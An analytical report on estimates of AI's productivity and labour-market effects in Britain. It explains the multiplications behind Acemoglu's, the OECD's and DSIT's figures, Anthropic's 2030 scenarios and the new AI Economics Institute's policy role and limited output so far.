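Suppose an economy spends £100 on all its tasks, from drafting contracts to laying bricks. Firms use AI for tasks that cost £5, which cuts their cost by a fifth. That saves £1, so the economy can produce the same output with £99 of labour, equipment and buildings. Its total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it) has risen by about one per cent.

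The gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Here that is 5% × 20% = 1%. This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem. It works well for small changes, but a large one changes how people spend their money, so the original shares no longer apply.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, applied the rule to the United States over ten years. Acemoglu, who wrote *Power and Progress* with the institute's chair, used four inputs:

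- **Exposure:** AI could do or speed up about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, measured by value.
- **Adoption:** firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years. This number came from research on computer vision, the kind of AI that recognises images.
- **Labour saving:** AI would cut the labour cost of each task by 27 per cent, the average from two experiments, in customer service and professional writing.
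- **Labour's share of costs:** wages make up about 53 per cent of the cost of these tasks, and AI would not reduce the rest.

Multiplying them gives:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

That is a gain of 0.66 per cent over a decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu then lowered this estimate to about 0.5 per cent, because the experiments had tested AI on tasks that are fairly easy to learn, and harder tasks would probably bring smaller savings.

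People who expect an AI boom find this result absurdly low, but they can get a boom from the same method by changing the numbers, as the table shows. The first row uses Acemoglu's numbers. The other rows change them for illustration but keep labour's share of costs at 53 per cent.

| | Exposure | Adoption | Labour saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
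| More exposure | 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.6% |
| More adoption | 20% | 60% | 27% | 1.7% |
| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 50% | 1.2% |
| All three changes | 50% | 60% | 50% | 8.0% |

Changing any one input alone leaves the gain at or below two per cent, but changing them all together multiplies the original gain by twelve. Moderately optimistic assumptions about each input therefore produce an extremely optimistic forecast.

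*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a review of published predictions, describes an estimate in which AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive. Cognitive work accounts for about 60 per cent of the economy, so in this estimate output rises by 18 per cent in ten years. That is 27 times Acemoglu's figure, mostly because the estimate applies the gain to all cognitive work, while in Acemoglu's forecast AI affects less than a twentieth of all tasks.

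The basic calculation also doesn't distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, that the same cost saving raises productivity by the same amount in either case. So a minister who knows only that AI will raise productivity by five per cent cannot tell whether it will put anyone out of work.

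### Where the £140 billion comes from

The government's figure of up to £140 billion of extra output a year starts with an OECD study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), which uses a similar multiplication. The study estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over ten years. For comparison, computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States during the 1990s boom.

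The OECD team put the saving on each task at 30 per cent, the average of the three most precise experimental results. Their result is nearly double what it would otherwise be because, unlike Acemoglu, they did not scale this saving down by labour's share of costs. They reasoned that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer.

AI could significantly speed up 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in finance, IT and professional services, against 10 to 30 per cent in sectors such as farming and construction. Britain does well on this measure because its five sectors most exposed to AI produce about 23 per cent of its output, compared with around 15 per cent in Germany, Italy and Japan.

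The OECD then assumed that AI would spread as earlier technologies did, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few firms were left to adopt it. Its slow scenario is based on the spread of electricity, its medium one on that of computers and the internet, and its fast one on that of mobile phones. In these scenarios, the share of British firms using AI rises from about 5 per cent in 2024 to 30, 47 or 60 per cent in 2034.

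A rough calculation shows how this can produce 1.3 points a year. If AI could speed up half of all tasks in the British economy (an illustrative figure) and adoption rose by 55 percentage points, total factor productivity would rise by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.55, or about 8 per cent. Output per hour would rise by more, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile for firms to buy more equipment. Dividing by labour's share of income, say 60 per cent, accounts for this and gives about 14 per cent over ten years, or close to 1.3 points a year.

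DSIT turned these growth rates into pounds. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) sets out the method and works through the medium scenario, which gives £117 billion. Putting the fast scenario into the same equations gives the figure that ministers quote:

1. Adoption grows by the same proportion each year, from 5 per cent in 2024 to 60 per cent in 2034. It reaches 22 per cent in 2030.
2. That is 37 per cent of the 2034 level.
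3. Growth of 1.27 points a year for ten years adds up to 13.5 per cent.
4. By 2030 the economy has 37 per cent of that gain, or about 5 per cent.
5. Five per cent of a £2.84 trillion economy is about £141 billion.

The £140 billion figure is for 2030, and only the fastest of three scenarios reaches it. The slow scenario gives £55 billion. Reeves gave the date as 2035, but the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), published the same day, gave 2030. She had probably confused the date with the OECD's ten-year horizon.

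The calculation has several weaknesses:

- **It counts some adoption twice.** The formula gives AI credit for the 5 per cent of firms that already used it in 2024, although the output of those firms is already in the baseline. Counting only new adoption would reduce the £141 billion to about £120 billion.
- **It changes the adoption curve.** DSIT replaced the OECD's S-shaped curve with steady compounding, which puts fewer adopters in 2030 for the same end point. This makes the estimate too low, so it partly offsets the first problem.
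- **The starting point is itself an estimate.** The OECD had no comparable adoption figures for Britain, so it predicted them from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries.
- **It assumes little improvement in AI.** The ratings of which tasks AI can speed up use language models from 2023, with extra software added in the medium and fast scenarios.

The British surveys that put adoption at 25 to 35 per cent can't be compared directly with the OECD's fast scenario, which reaches 22 per cent in 2030, because the OECD counts only firms that use AI regularly in their core business. Britain may be ahead of the OECD's path or behind it. The institute could find out which fairly cheaply by measuring adoption using the OECD's definition.

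Other large figures are not comparable with the government's £140 billion. The consultancy BCG used almost the same formula to estimate a British gain of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* presents this as £400 billion to £1 trillion because it adds up the extra output from ten years. The top of that range is about seven times the government's figure, even though BCG's growth estimate is lower than the OECD's.

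### Substitution and job changes

The institute also wants to test "substitution elasticities". An elasticity of substitution measures how far people switch between two things when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. Suppose AI makes legal drafting 10 per cent cheaper relative to negotiation, which still needs a human lawyer. If the elasticity is 0.5, clients buy about 5 per cent more drafting relative to negotiation, and drafting takes a smaller share of their spending. If the elasticity is 2, they buy about 20 per cent more, and drafting takes a larger share.

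If the elasticity is below one, the tasks that AI can't do become bottlenecks. People who do them earn more, and each further improvement in AI adds less to growth. If it is above one, spending moves towards the work AI does well, so AI keeps becoming more important. Korinek and colleagues used 0.5, which traces back to a study of just three broad groups of occupations. Published estimates range from below one to above one, so economists don't agree on which case applies.

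The supply of capital matters as well. If investors can quickly build all the data centres and equipment that AI requires, competition keeps their returns down and workers get most of the gain. In one worked example from the Anthropic paper, average wages end up 5.5 per cent higher than without AI if capital is unlimited, but only 1.9 per cent higher with a more realistic supply, although AI is equally productive in both cases.

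"Labour reallocation" means how workers who lose one job find another. In American data, only 19 per cent of unemployed people from office and professional jobs who find work move into a different kind of occupation, such as construction or care. Among managers and professionals, the share is about 10 per cent. If AI reduces office employment gradually, many people can retire or move to another office job, and unemployment hardly changes. If the reduction takes only three years, many office workers, such as accountants, have to change occupation at the same time and compete with each other for work.

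Korinek and colleagues include this friction but understate it. In their model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's wage. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 per cent less than before, and those who change occupation lose the most. The institute would also need British figures, because benefits, housing costs and training in Britain differ from those in the United States.

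### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast, such as those the OBR makes, is someone's view of what will probably happen, and people can later compare it with the results. A scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions were true. It can be useful even if it never happens, as long as the results follow from the assumptions. The £140 billion figure comes from a scenario, and neither the OECD nor DSIT attached a probability to it. Ministers are right to say "up to", but listeners are likely to mistake the figure for a forecast.

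Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for the US economy in 2030, each with different assumptions about AI. They say the scenarios are "not predictions".

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where it is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
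| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2 per cent and unemployment 3.8 per cent. In the extreme scenario, wages for office and professional workers are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations are about a third higher, because workers such as electricians and carers are scarce in a much richer economy.

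The three scenarios differ less in their assumptions than in their results. None of the three inputs that determine productivity is more than four times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. But because the inputs are multiplied together, AI raises total factor productivity by 13.4 per cent in the extreme scenario and 0.7 per cent in the modest one, a gain almost twenty times as large.

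The extreme scenario should also worry a Treasury that relies on taxing wages. GDP is a third higher, yet total income from work is only 0.5 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. Owners of capital receive almost all of the extra income. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that growth on this scale would give governments options that are "unimaginable today". Governments would have those options only if they could tax profits and other capital income, some of which may belong to companies in another country.

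Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in making it look important. But it has published the equations and assumptions, and its online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets anyone change them. This is more open than the institute has promised to be with its own models.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Prime Minister, published scenarios for Britain in *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (November 2024). In these scenarios, AI eventually displaces 1 to 3 million jobs, but gradually, with losses peaking at 60,000 to 275,000 a year. Britain lost about 450,000 jobs in an average year of the previous decade, so even the higher peak would be manageable. The institute estimated that AI would raise unemployment by up to 180,000 by 2030, but that most of this increase would later reverse as growth created new jobs. It also estimated that AI would raise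 GDP by 0.6 to 6 per cent by 2035.

Those reassuring results depend heavily on how quickly employers cut jobs. If employers cut 3 million jobs in five years, the losses would average 600,000 a year, more than twice the highest peak in the report. The results also depend on new work appearing. The Tony Blair Institute expected this because new technologies have created enough jobs in the past, but in Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI creates no new tasks for people.

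If British unemployment rose by as much as it does in Anthropic's extreme scenario, about 2.7 million more people would be out of work, fifteen times the Tony Blair Institute's highest estimate for 2030. Averaging the two would not produce a sensible forecast. The AI Economics Institute could instead say which observations would make each scenario more likely, such as firms handing a growing share of work entirely to AI, or displaced office workers taking longer to find jobs.

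Such signs may not appear for a while, because almost all the difference between Anthropic's scenarios comes after 2027. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anton Korinek, the paper's lead author, expects the next year or two to reveal how fast AI is improving and spreading, but other economic shocks could hide the early signals.

### Do these models neglect demand?

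Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, made the more basic objection in December 2026 that almost all economic studies of AI look at supply, meaning how much more people could produce, and few cover what the extra production would be for. Growth comes from meeting needs that people value, and a technology that solves a problem completely may stop contributing to growth.

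Coyle's best examples are electricity and printing. Both transformed the economy, but electricity generation is now only about 2 per cent of British GDP and printing 0.5 per cent, because they became so cheap that people spend little on them. In the mid-nineteenth century a person had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light, and by the late twentieth century less than half a second. She expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, while human relationships and trust become more valuable.

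The Anthropic model already includes part of this argument. An elasticity of 0.5 means that as AI makes tasks cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on everything else, which is why wages outside the office rise so much in the extreme scenario. A small share of GDP also doesn't mean that a technology has contributed little. Electricity may be only 2 per cent of the economy, but most of the rest depends on it to operate.

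Coyle's argument is stronger over the long run. Once people spend only 2 per cent of their income on something, making it another 10 per cent cheaper raises productivity by just 0.2 per cent. Extending Anthropic's 15 per cent growth rate to 2050 would mean assuming that people keep finding valuable new uses for cognitive work as it gets cheaper. They might, but the paper stops at 2030 and gives no evidence either way.

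She is also right that the models largely leave out total spending. If many office workers lose their jobs, they will spend less in shops and restaurants, which may then lay off staff. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this kind of spiral. The Bank of England could respond by cutting interest rates and the Treasury by spending more, but both would need time to recognise the problem. This omission matters more to a chancellor than the eventual size of the AI sector, because the fall in spending could push unemployment in the extreme scenario above 12 per cent.

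OECD economists have tried to include some effects of demand. Their presentation of *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) noted that the overall gain depends on whether customers want the extra output. Their model, which allows for links between sectors, still gave 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, according to the OECD's summary of the paper. Demand between sectors therefore seems to limit the gains without eliminating them. A later OECD study, *AI meets trade* (2026), adds international trade, which matters for the UK because it exports so many services. If AI makes British legal advice cheaper, for example, some of the benefit goes to clients abroad.

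Coyle's objection could also mean the models are too pessimistic. They mostly count savings on work that people already do, but a new medicine or a new kind of service doesn't reduce the cost of any existing task. Korinek and colleagues do let AI speed up research, but even in their extreme scenario this adds well under one per cent to productivity by 2030, which they describe as likely to be a lower bound.

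### What better AI does to older estimates

AI has improved so much since 2025 that most of the inputs above are out of date. Acemoglu's estimates of savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and the OECD's exposure ratings rest on what language models could do in 2023. AI systems can now work as agents, carrying out long pieces of work with little human help, so they can speed up more tasks and save more on each one.

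The OECD's calculation multiplies its inputs, so changes in them could have a large effect on the estimates. If AI could now help with 70 per cent of tasks instead of 50, and saved 45 per cent on each instead of 30, the calculation would give a gain about twice as large, even if no more firms adopted AI. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has yet redone the British estimate for current AI models.

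The evidence on savings per task is especially uncertain. Korinek and colleagues start from gains of about 35 to 57 per cent in mid-2026, based partly on trials at real firms. An analysis of conversations with Claude suggested that people could finish the tasks they brought to it almost five times as fast. Some of the gap comes from checking and corrections, which better models should reduce, and from waiting for colleagues.

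Adoption does not automatically keep up with what AI can do. As Korinek told NPR, AI that "can do amazing things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it. A hospital may need years to change its procedures and computer systems, however good the latest model is. Better AI may speed up adoption, because an agent that can use existing software requires less reorganisation, but it could also widen the gap between what is possible and what firms do.

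The older estimates are therefore probably too low for what AI could eventually add, but they may still be too high for a particular year. Their most outdated assumption is the Tony Blair Institute's decision to leave out artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task). It left out such systems because they were "still thought to be some decades away", citing forecasters who gave them only a 12 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. A government planning for 2030 can no longer leave them out of its scenarios. The AI Economics Institute should also retest exposure and savings whenever AI improves substantially, because an estimate that takes two years to produce could be based on models that nobody uses any more.

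## How is the institute meant to shape growth policy, and what has it done so far?

The institute is meant to support a policy of getting British firms to use AI quickly. Reeves launched it on 8 June 2026 at the AI Adoption Summit, a meeting of technology companies, other employers and trade unions. She told them that adoption was "where the biggest gains lie" and that she wanted the UK to be the fastest adopter of AI in the G7.

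AI is only one part of growth policy, and many economists would not put it first. In *Results from the UK growth survey 2026*, Lawrence, Serôdio and Stubbs (2026) asked more than 100 economists and policy experts what was holding Britain back. Respondents mainly blamed too little housing in London and the South East, poor transport elsewhere, and too little energy and grid capacity. Better evidence on AI won't fix the housing shortage, but it could show whether expensive electricity is also slowing AI adoption.

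### What would "fastest adoption in the G7" mean?

The government does not appear to have defined the aim. Reeves set it in March and repeated it in June, both times without giving a measure, a starting point or a deadline.

"Fastest" could refer to the speed of adoption or to its level. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of firms using AI rises over two years from 10 to 25 per cent in Italy and from 40 to 60 per cent in Canada. Italy's share has multiplied by 2.5 and Canada's by 1.5, but Canada has added more percentage points and still has a much higher share, so both governments could claim to be fastest.

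The government also has to decide how to measure AI adoption. The share of firms using AI is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show how much they use it. Blair McDougall, then the minister for small business, told MPs in July that adoption was "often quite widespread but quite shallow", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). If the aim is higher productivity, the share of working hours in which people use AI would be a better measure.

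Differences between industries also complicate a ranking of countries. According to techUK (2026), 51 per cent of creative businesses and 39 per cent of digital and technology firms use AI, compared with 25 per cent of businesses across the economy. A country with many film studios and software companies could therefore rank first without any help from policy.

The G7 countries also survey firms differently. The EU's survey, which includes France, Germany and Italy, covers firms with at least ten employees. The main American survey includes smaller firms and asks about AI use in the previous two weeks. Someone has to make these figures comparable before anyone can say which country is adopting AI fastest. Without an agreed measure, ministers could improve Britain's position just by handing out chatbot subscriptions. The institute is well placed to make the figures comparable, since its first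 research question is about the pace, pattern and depth of adoption.

### The June package

At the summit the government announced more than £200 million to help companies adopt AI and workers learn to use it. The UK government and techUK listed these main items:

- £100 million to expand Bridge AI, a scheme that matches British companies with British AI suppliers and gives them practical help.
- £53 million for other adoption projects, including an expansion of the Tech Town programme, which began in Barnsley, and £4 million for AI scholarships with industry placements.
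- £5 million for each AI Growth Zone, an area where the government speeds up the building of data centres. The money is for local businesses and training.
- £20 million for the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, in which employers, unions and young people will look at what AI is doing to first jobs.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in July about five growth zones, which would total £25 million. The four items then come to £198 million, if the alliance's £20 million is not part of the £53 million. techUK also lists £200 million for TechFirst, a programme that includes training for 400,000 young people in disadvantaged schools, but this seems to be separate money.

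Britain has roughly 1.4 million private employers, so £200 million is about £140 for each of them. That is too little to subsidise everyone, so the government has to find out which kinds of help work and hope that other firms copy the results.

The package also included six industry plans, written by "AI Champions" from those industries. The plans describe similar obstacles: missing skills, managers who don't understand AI, poor access to data, and trouble turning a pilot into everyday use. The government welcomed the plans but said they were not part of its strategy. It agreed to meet the champions every quarter to check progress.

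So far, the government's main evidence of progress on skills is the number of courses completed through its AI Skills Boost programme, which aims to train ten million workers by 2030. By June the total was more than 1.7 million, but one person can complete several courses, and a certificate does not show that anyone works differently afterwards.

### From a finding to a decision

The AI Economics Institute is meant to gather evidence or run models to answer questions that arise from a department's priorities, and the department then decides what to do. The institute says evidence should reach policymakers "in the right form, at the right time". The Treasury has to agree to any decision that costs money, so it helps that the Treasury is one of the institute's parent departments.

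No published document requires ministers to consult the institute or respond to its findings. Its clearest route to influencing decisions is the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, chaired by Mike Clancy, who leads the trade union Prospect, and Katie Gallagher, the AI Champion for digital and technology firms. techUK expects the alliance to draw on the institute's evidence for a first report due in autumn 2026 and a final one in summer 2027. The institute had only a few months to contribute to the first report. Linking tax records to surveys takes much longer, so the alliance would probably have to start with LinkedIn data.

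Larger decisions will come with the government's 10 Year Plan and the next spending review, which HM Treasury mentions in the 2026 Budget. Spending reviews set departments' budgets for several years, so even an excellent finding that arrives a month late may have to wait for the following review.

The government has already had to replace its £400 billion AI growth figure, which came from a report that Google commissioned. It now expects £120 billion by 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*. That is 70 per cent lower and close to the middle of DSIT's three scenarios. The correction has not been attributed to the institute, but the institute should prevent this kind of mistake.

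Ministers were also still working out which part of the economy they most wanted AI to help. In July, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked whether the aim was to build a booming AI industry, keep Britain's strongest sectors ahead, or fix low productivity everywhere else. He summed up the reply as "We are figuring it out", and McDougall accepted there was "an element of that". These aims call for different spending, so the institute's evidence would be more useful if ministers first chose between them.

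### What should retraining money pay for?

The government is funding several kinds of training without knowing which kind people will need because of AI. Besides the short AI courses, in September it restored the Union Learning Fund, which supports training that unions arrange at work. The TUC (2026), the national federation of trade unions, said this "rights the wrong" of the Conservatives' decision to scrap it. In November, four projects in Barnsley won a share of just over £800,000 to teach practical AI skills, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026).

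Care and building are among the jobs least exposed to AI. The Barnsley projects may help workers do their paperwork faster, but they are mainly a way of spreading the use of AI and do little for an accounts clerk whose job disappears.

Suppose the institute followed 1,000 office administrators whose employers had adopted AI. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each of these results would point to a different policy:

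- If 950 kept their jobs but had new tasks, short courses at work would suit most of them.
- If 300 lost their jobs and most were still looking a year later, they would need longer courses and money to live on while they studied.
- If hardly anyone lost a job but employers stopped hiring beginners, retraining the existing staff would miss the problem. Subsidised first jobs or apprenticeships would be a better use of the money.

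The choice matters because the costs are so different. With £10 million, the government could put 50,000 people through a £200 course, or support 500 people through a year of retraining at £20,000 each. The American payroll evidence looks most like the third case, but the British evidence is too weak to show which case applies.

The institute could also test the training. When a course has more applicants than places, the organisers could choose participants by lottery. Payroll records would then show whether those who got a place earned more two years later than those who didn't. This would be a much better measure of the course than the number of certificates awarded.

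### How should the government help small firms?

The government has tried subsidising software before. Under Help to Grow: Digital, small firms could get up to £5,000 off approved products, but few took up the offer and the scheme closed early in 2023. McDougall told the Business and Trade Committee that firms had not used the discounts because they weren't given support alongside them. He added that owners worry about getting locked into a product.

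His explanation is plausible, and Bridge AI would be a good way to test it. The government could give some firms a discount, some an adviser and some both, and ask the rest to wait a year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the waiting firms then used AI in their main business, against 12 per cent of those with a discount, 15 per cent of those with an adviser and 25 per cent of those with both. The government should then stop offering discounts on their own.

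Ministers should judge the scheme on productivity and trainee hiring as well as adoption. If the firms that got both kinds of help also produced more per hour and hired as many trainees as before, ministers would have a strong case for expanding the scheme. If productivity rose but trainee hiring fell, they might make help conditional on keeping trainee posts. If productivity did not rise, the money would do more good elsewhere, even if adoption was high.

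At £10,000 per firm, £100 million would reach 10,000 firms, less than one per cent of employers. The evidence from them could be worth more than the direct help. But the June announcements don't commit the government to a trial like this, and once every firm has had the same offer, no fair comparison group will be left.

Some large firms need direction too. John Cooper, a Conservative MP on the committee, described a visit to Newcastle University, where staff recalled a household-name company telling them, "Give us AI". The company had no idea what it wanted the AI to do, so a subsidy would not have helped.

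### Can the government promote AI and measure its harms?

Simon Johnson has been asked both to promote AI adoption and to assess its effects. In November 2025, before the institute existed, the government made him an AI Ambassador with a focus on "accelerating adoption while ensuring the benefits are broadly shared", according to MIT's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* (2025). He also leads the Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize. He has long warned that technology can leave workers worse off, so he is unlikely to promote AI uncritically. Even if he assesses it honestly, others should be able to check the evidence.

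The government says that adopting AI and protecting workers support each other. Kate Dearden, then the employment rights minister, told the committee that successful adoption "has to bring workers with us". Narayan argued that public support for AI will last only if the gains reach people and places across the country.

This argument is largely right, because staff who fear for their jobs have little reason to show a manager which of their tasks AI could do. But it doesn't apply to a firm that profits from AI by employing fewer people. Staff there would be right to distrust the project, and a government that wanted both fast adoption and secure jobs would have to choose between them. The institute's findings would matter most in such cases, but they would also be least welcome.

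Ministers have also considered the harms. On the day of the hearing, Dearden launched a consultation on technology that employers use to monitor workers, with options ranging from official guidance to regulation. She said the government wanted more evidence before deciding.

Unions want workers to have more protection now. Eastern Eye's *One in 25 UK workers say AI cost them job* reports that the TUC backed the study in which four per cent of workers said AI had cost them a job, and that the think tank that ran it called for stronger protections as adoption speeds up. The survey is a poor measure of job losses, for the reasons given earlier, but the case for protection doesn't depend on it because AI can make a job worse without eliminating it.

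techUK, which represents technology companies, is more cautious about the harms. It noted that the June hiring figures from LinkedIn gave no causal evidence that AI was reducing entry-level recruitment at scale, and argued for watching the data instead of assuming the result. That is fair, but those figures could not have shown a causal effect even if there was one. techUK also praised the institute as an "independent" source of analysis, which is more than the government has promised.

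In March, the Resolution Foundation took a position somewhere between the two, favouring monitoring but with readiness to act fast if unemployment rises sharply. This seems the most useful advice, because proof that AI caused a fall in jobs could take years. Ministers could agree in advance what would make them act. For example, they could promise extra apprenticeships if employment among people in their early twenties fell by five per cent more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, and the gap lasted six months. They would not need to know exactly how much of the fall was due to AI, since young people would need the jobs either way.

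### What changed under Healey

In March, Reeves's Treasury announced that the UK would "win" the AI race. By October, John Healey was promising an approach that "doesn't leave workers behind" and protects the country's interests, according to HM Treasury. He said he shared working people's concerns and wanted them to feel the benefits across the country.

This is mostly a change of emphasis. Reeves had also promised workers a share of the gains, and nothing shows that Healey has dropped her G7 aim, though his statement did not mention a race. Burnham's team was reportedly uneasy about the old approach before he took office. At the July hearing, Byrne cited a Financial Times report that they worried about a model centred on the United States and "unfettered tech boosterism".

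Most of the money went to the second half of Healey's promise. About two-thirds of his October package, £415 million, went to biosecurity, cyber defence, the AI Security Institute and a new centre to find weaknesses in critical systems. By Budget day, the total for AI safety and British technology firms had passed £700 million.

Healey's other phrase, "good growth in every postcode", could change what the institute needs to measure. Britain could have the fastest AI adoption in the G7 with most of it in London, so ministers would need local figures for places like Barnsley, as well as national ones, to judge progress towards Healey's aim.

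His main new idea for the institute itself was the August plan to share information and evidence with the other G7 countries. The UK government did not name any partner countries or give a start date.

Cooperation could still solve some of the institute's hardest problems. The seven countries could agree on one definition of adoption, which would give the G7 aim a clear meaning. They could also compare similar firms under different national policies. If junior hiring at accountancy firms fell in Britain but not in Canada, for instance, the cut in British apprenticeship funding would seem a more likely cause than AI, which both countries have. But governments competing to adopt AI fastest may not want to share figures that show them falling behind.

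### Is it the first institute of its kind?

At the summit, Reeves called the institute the first government-backed institute of its kind in the world. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Joint Statement, which made the same claim, and the government repeated it in August.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "of its kind" means. Britain was not the first country with a public body that studies AI and jobs. Germany's labour ministry set up an AI observatory in 2020 to study AI's effects on work and society. In 2021 France's labour ministry and Inria, the national computer science institute, created LaborIA, a research laboratory that studies AI in the workplace. In July 2025 the White House published plans for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the US Department of Labor, with regular analysis and scenario planning. The institute was not the first such body in Britain either,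 since the Future of Work Unit came before it.

The AIEI has a wider remit than the German and French bodies, covering productivity, trade, profits and the public finances as well as work. It also belongs partly to a finance ministry and has an agreement with four of the largest AI companies. No earlier public body seems to combine all of these, so a narrow version of the claim may well be true. However, the institute has not used this combination to produce any findings, which makes the distinction less impressive.

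In July 2026, a month after the institute opened, more than 200 experts called for new institutions. Britain can cite the institute as an early example of one that studies AI's effects, but the institute has no power to regulate AI companies, tax their profits or support people who lose their jobs.

### What the institute has produced

By early December 2026, very little of the institute's work was public. It appears to have published two papers under its own name, both on its first day and both describing plans. Most of the other work that people might credit to it came from elsewhere or began before it existed.

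| Date in 2026 | Work | Whose it was |
|---|---|---|
| January | Review of evidence on AI and the labour market | Government review linked to the Future of Work Unit |
| Before June | Pilot study of AI and workers' productivity | AI Security Institute, with the Future of Work Unit |
| 8 June | Founding paper, including the Joint Statement | The institute |
| 8 June | Prospectus | The institute |
| 8 June | Figures on entry-level hiring | A LinkedIn partnership that the institute inherited |
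| August | Purchase of workforce data for up to £80,000 | The official notice names AISI and the Future of Work Unit |

The UK government concluded in the January review that the evidence was not clear enough to answer many of the most important policy questions, and gave the Future of Work Unit the job of filling the gap. The institute took over that job in June. It does not appear to have published any original findings, dashboards or scenarios since, or to have announced a call for outside research, although it promised in its prospectus to commission some.

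Parliament has learned little more. In July, Dearden mentioned the institute to the Business and Trade Committee as part of wider work across government, but cited no findings. The November answer on graduate jobs contained none either. The institute may have advised ministers privately, as its remit allows, but there is no public evidence that it has changed a decision.

Six months is a short time to hire economists and get access to tax records. The institute also lost one of its parent departments after six weeks, and its extra funding came only in October. Still, the AI Security Institute, on which it was modelled, moved faster, opening in November 2023 and publishing its first test results by May 2024. That institute had a head start because it grew out of a task force that had already spent months hiring researchers, and testing a chatbot is quicker than measuring an economy. But the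 AIEI also inherited a team, as well as LinkedIn data that already ran to April. An update of the June hiring figures would have been a modest first publication, and it would have shown ministers whether the fall in entry-level jobs was getting worse.
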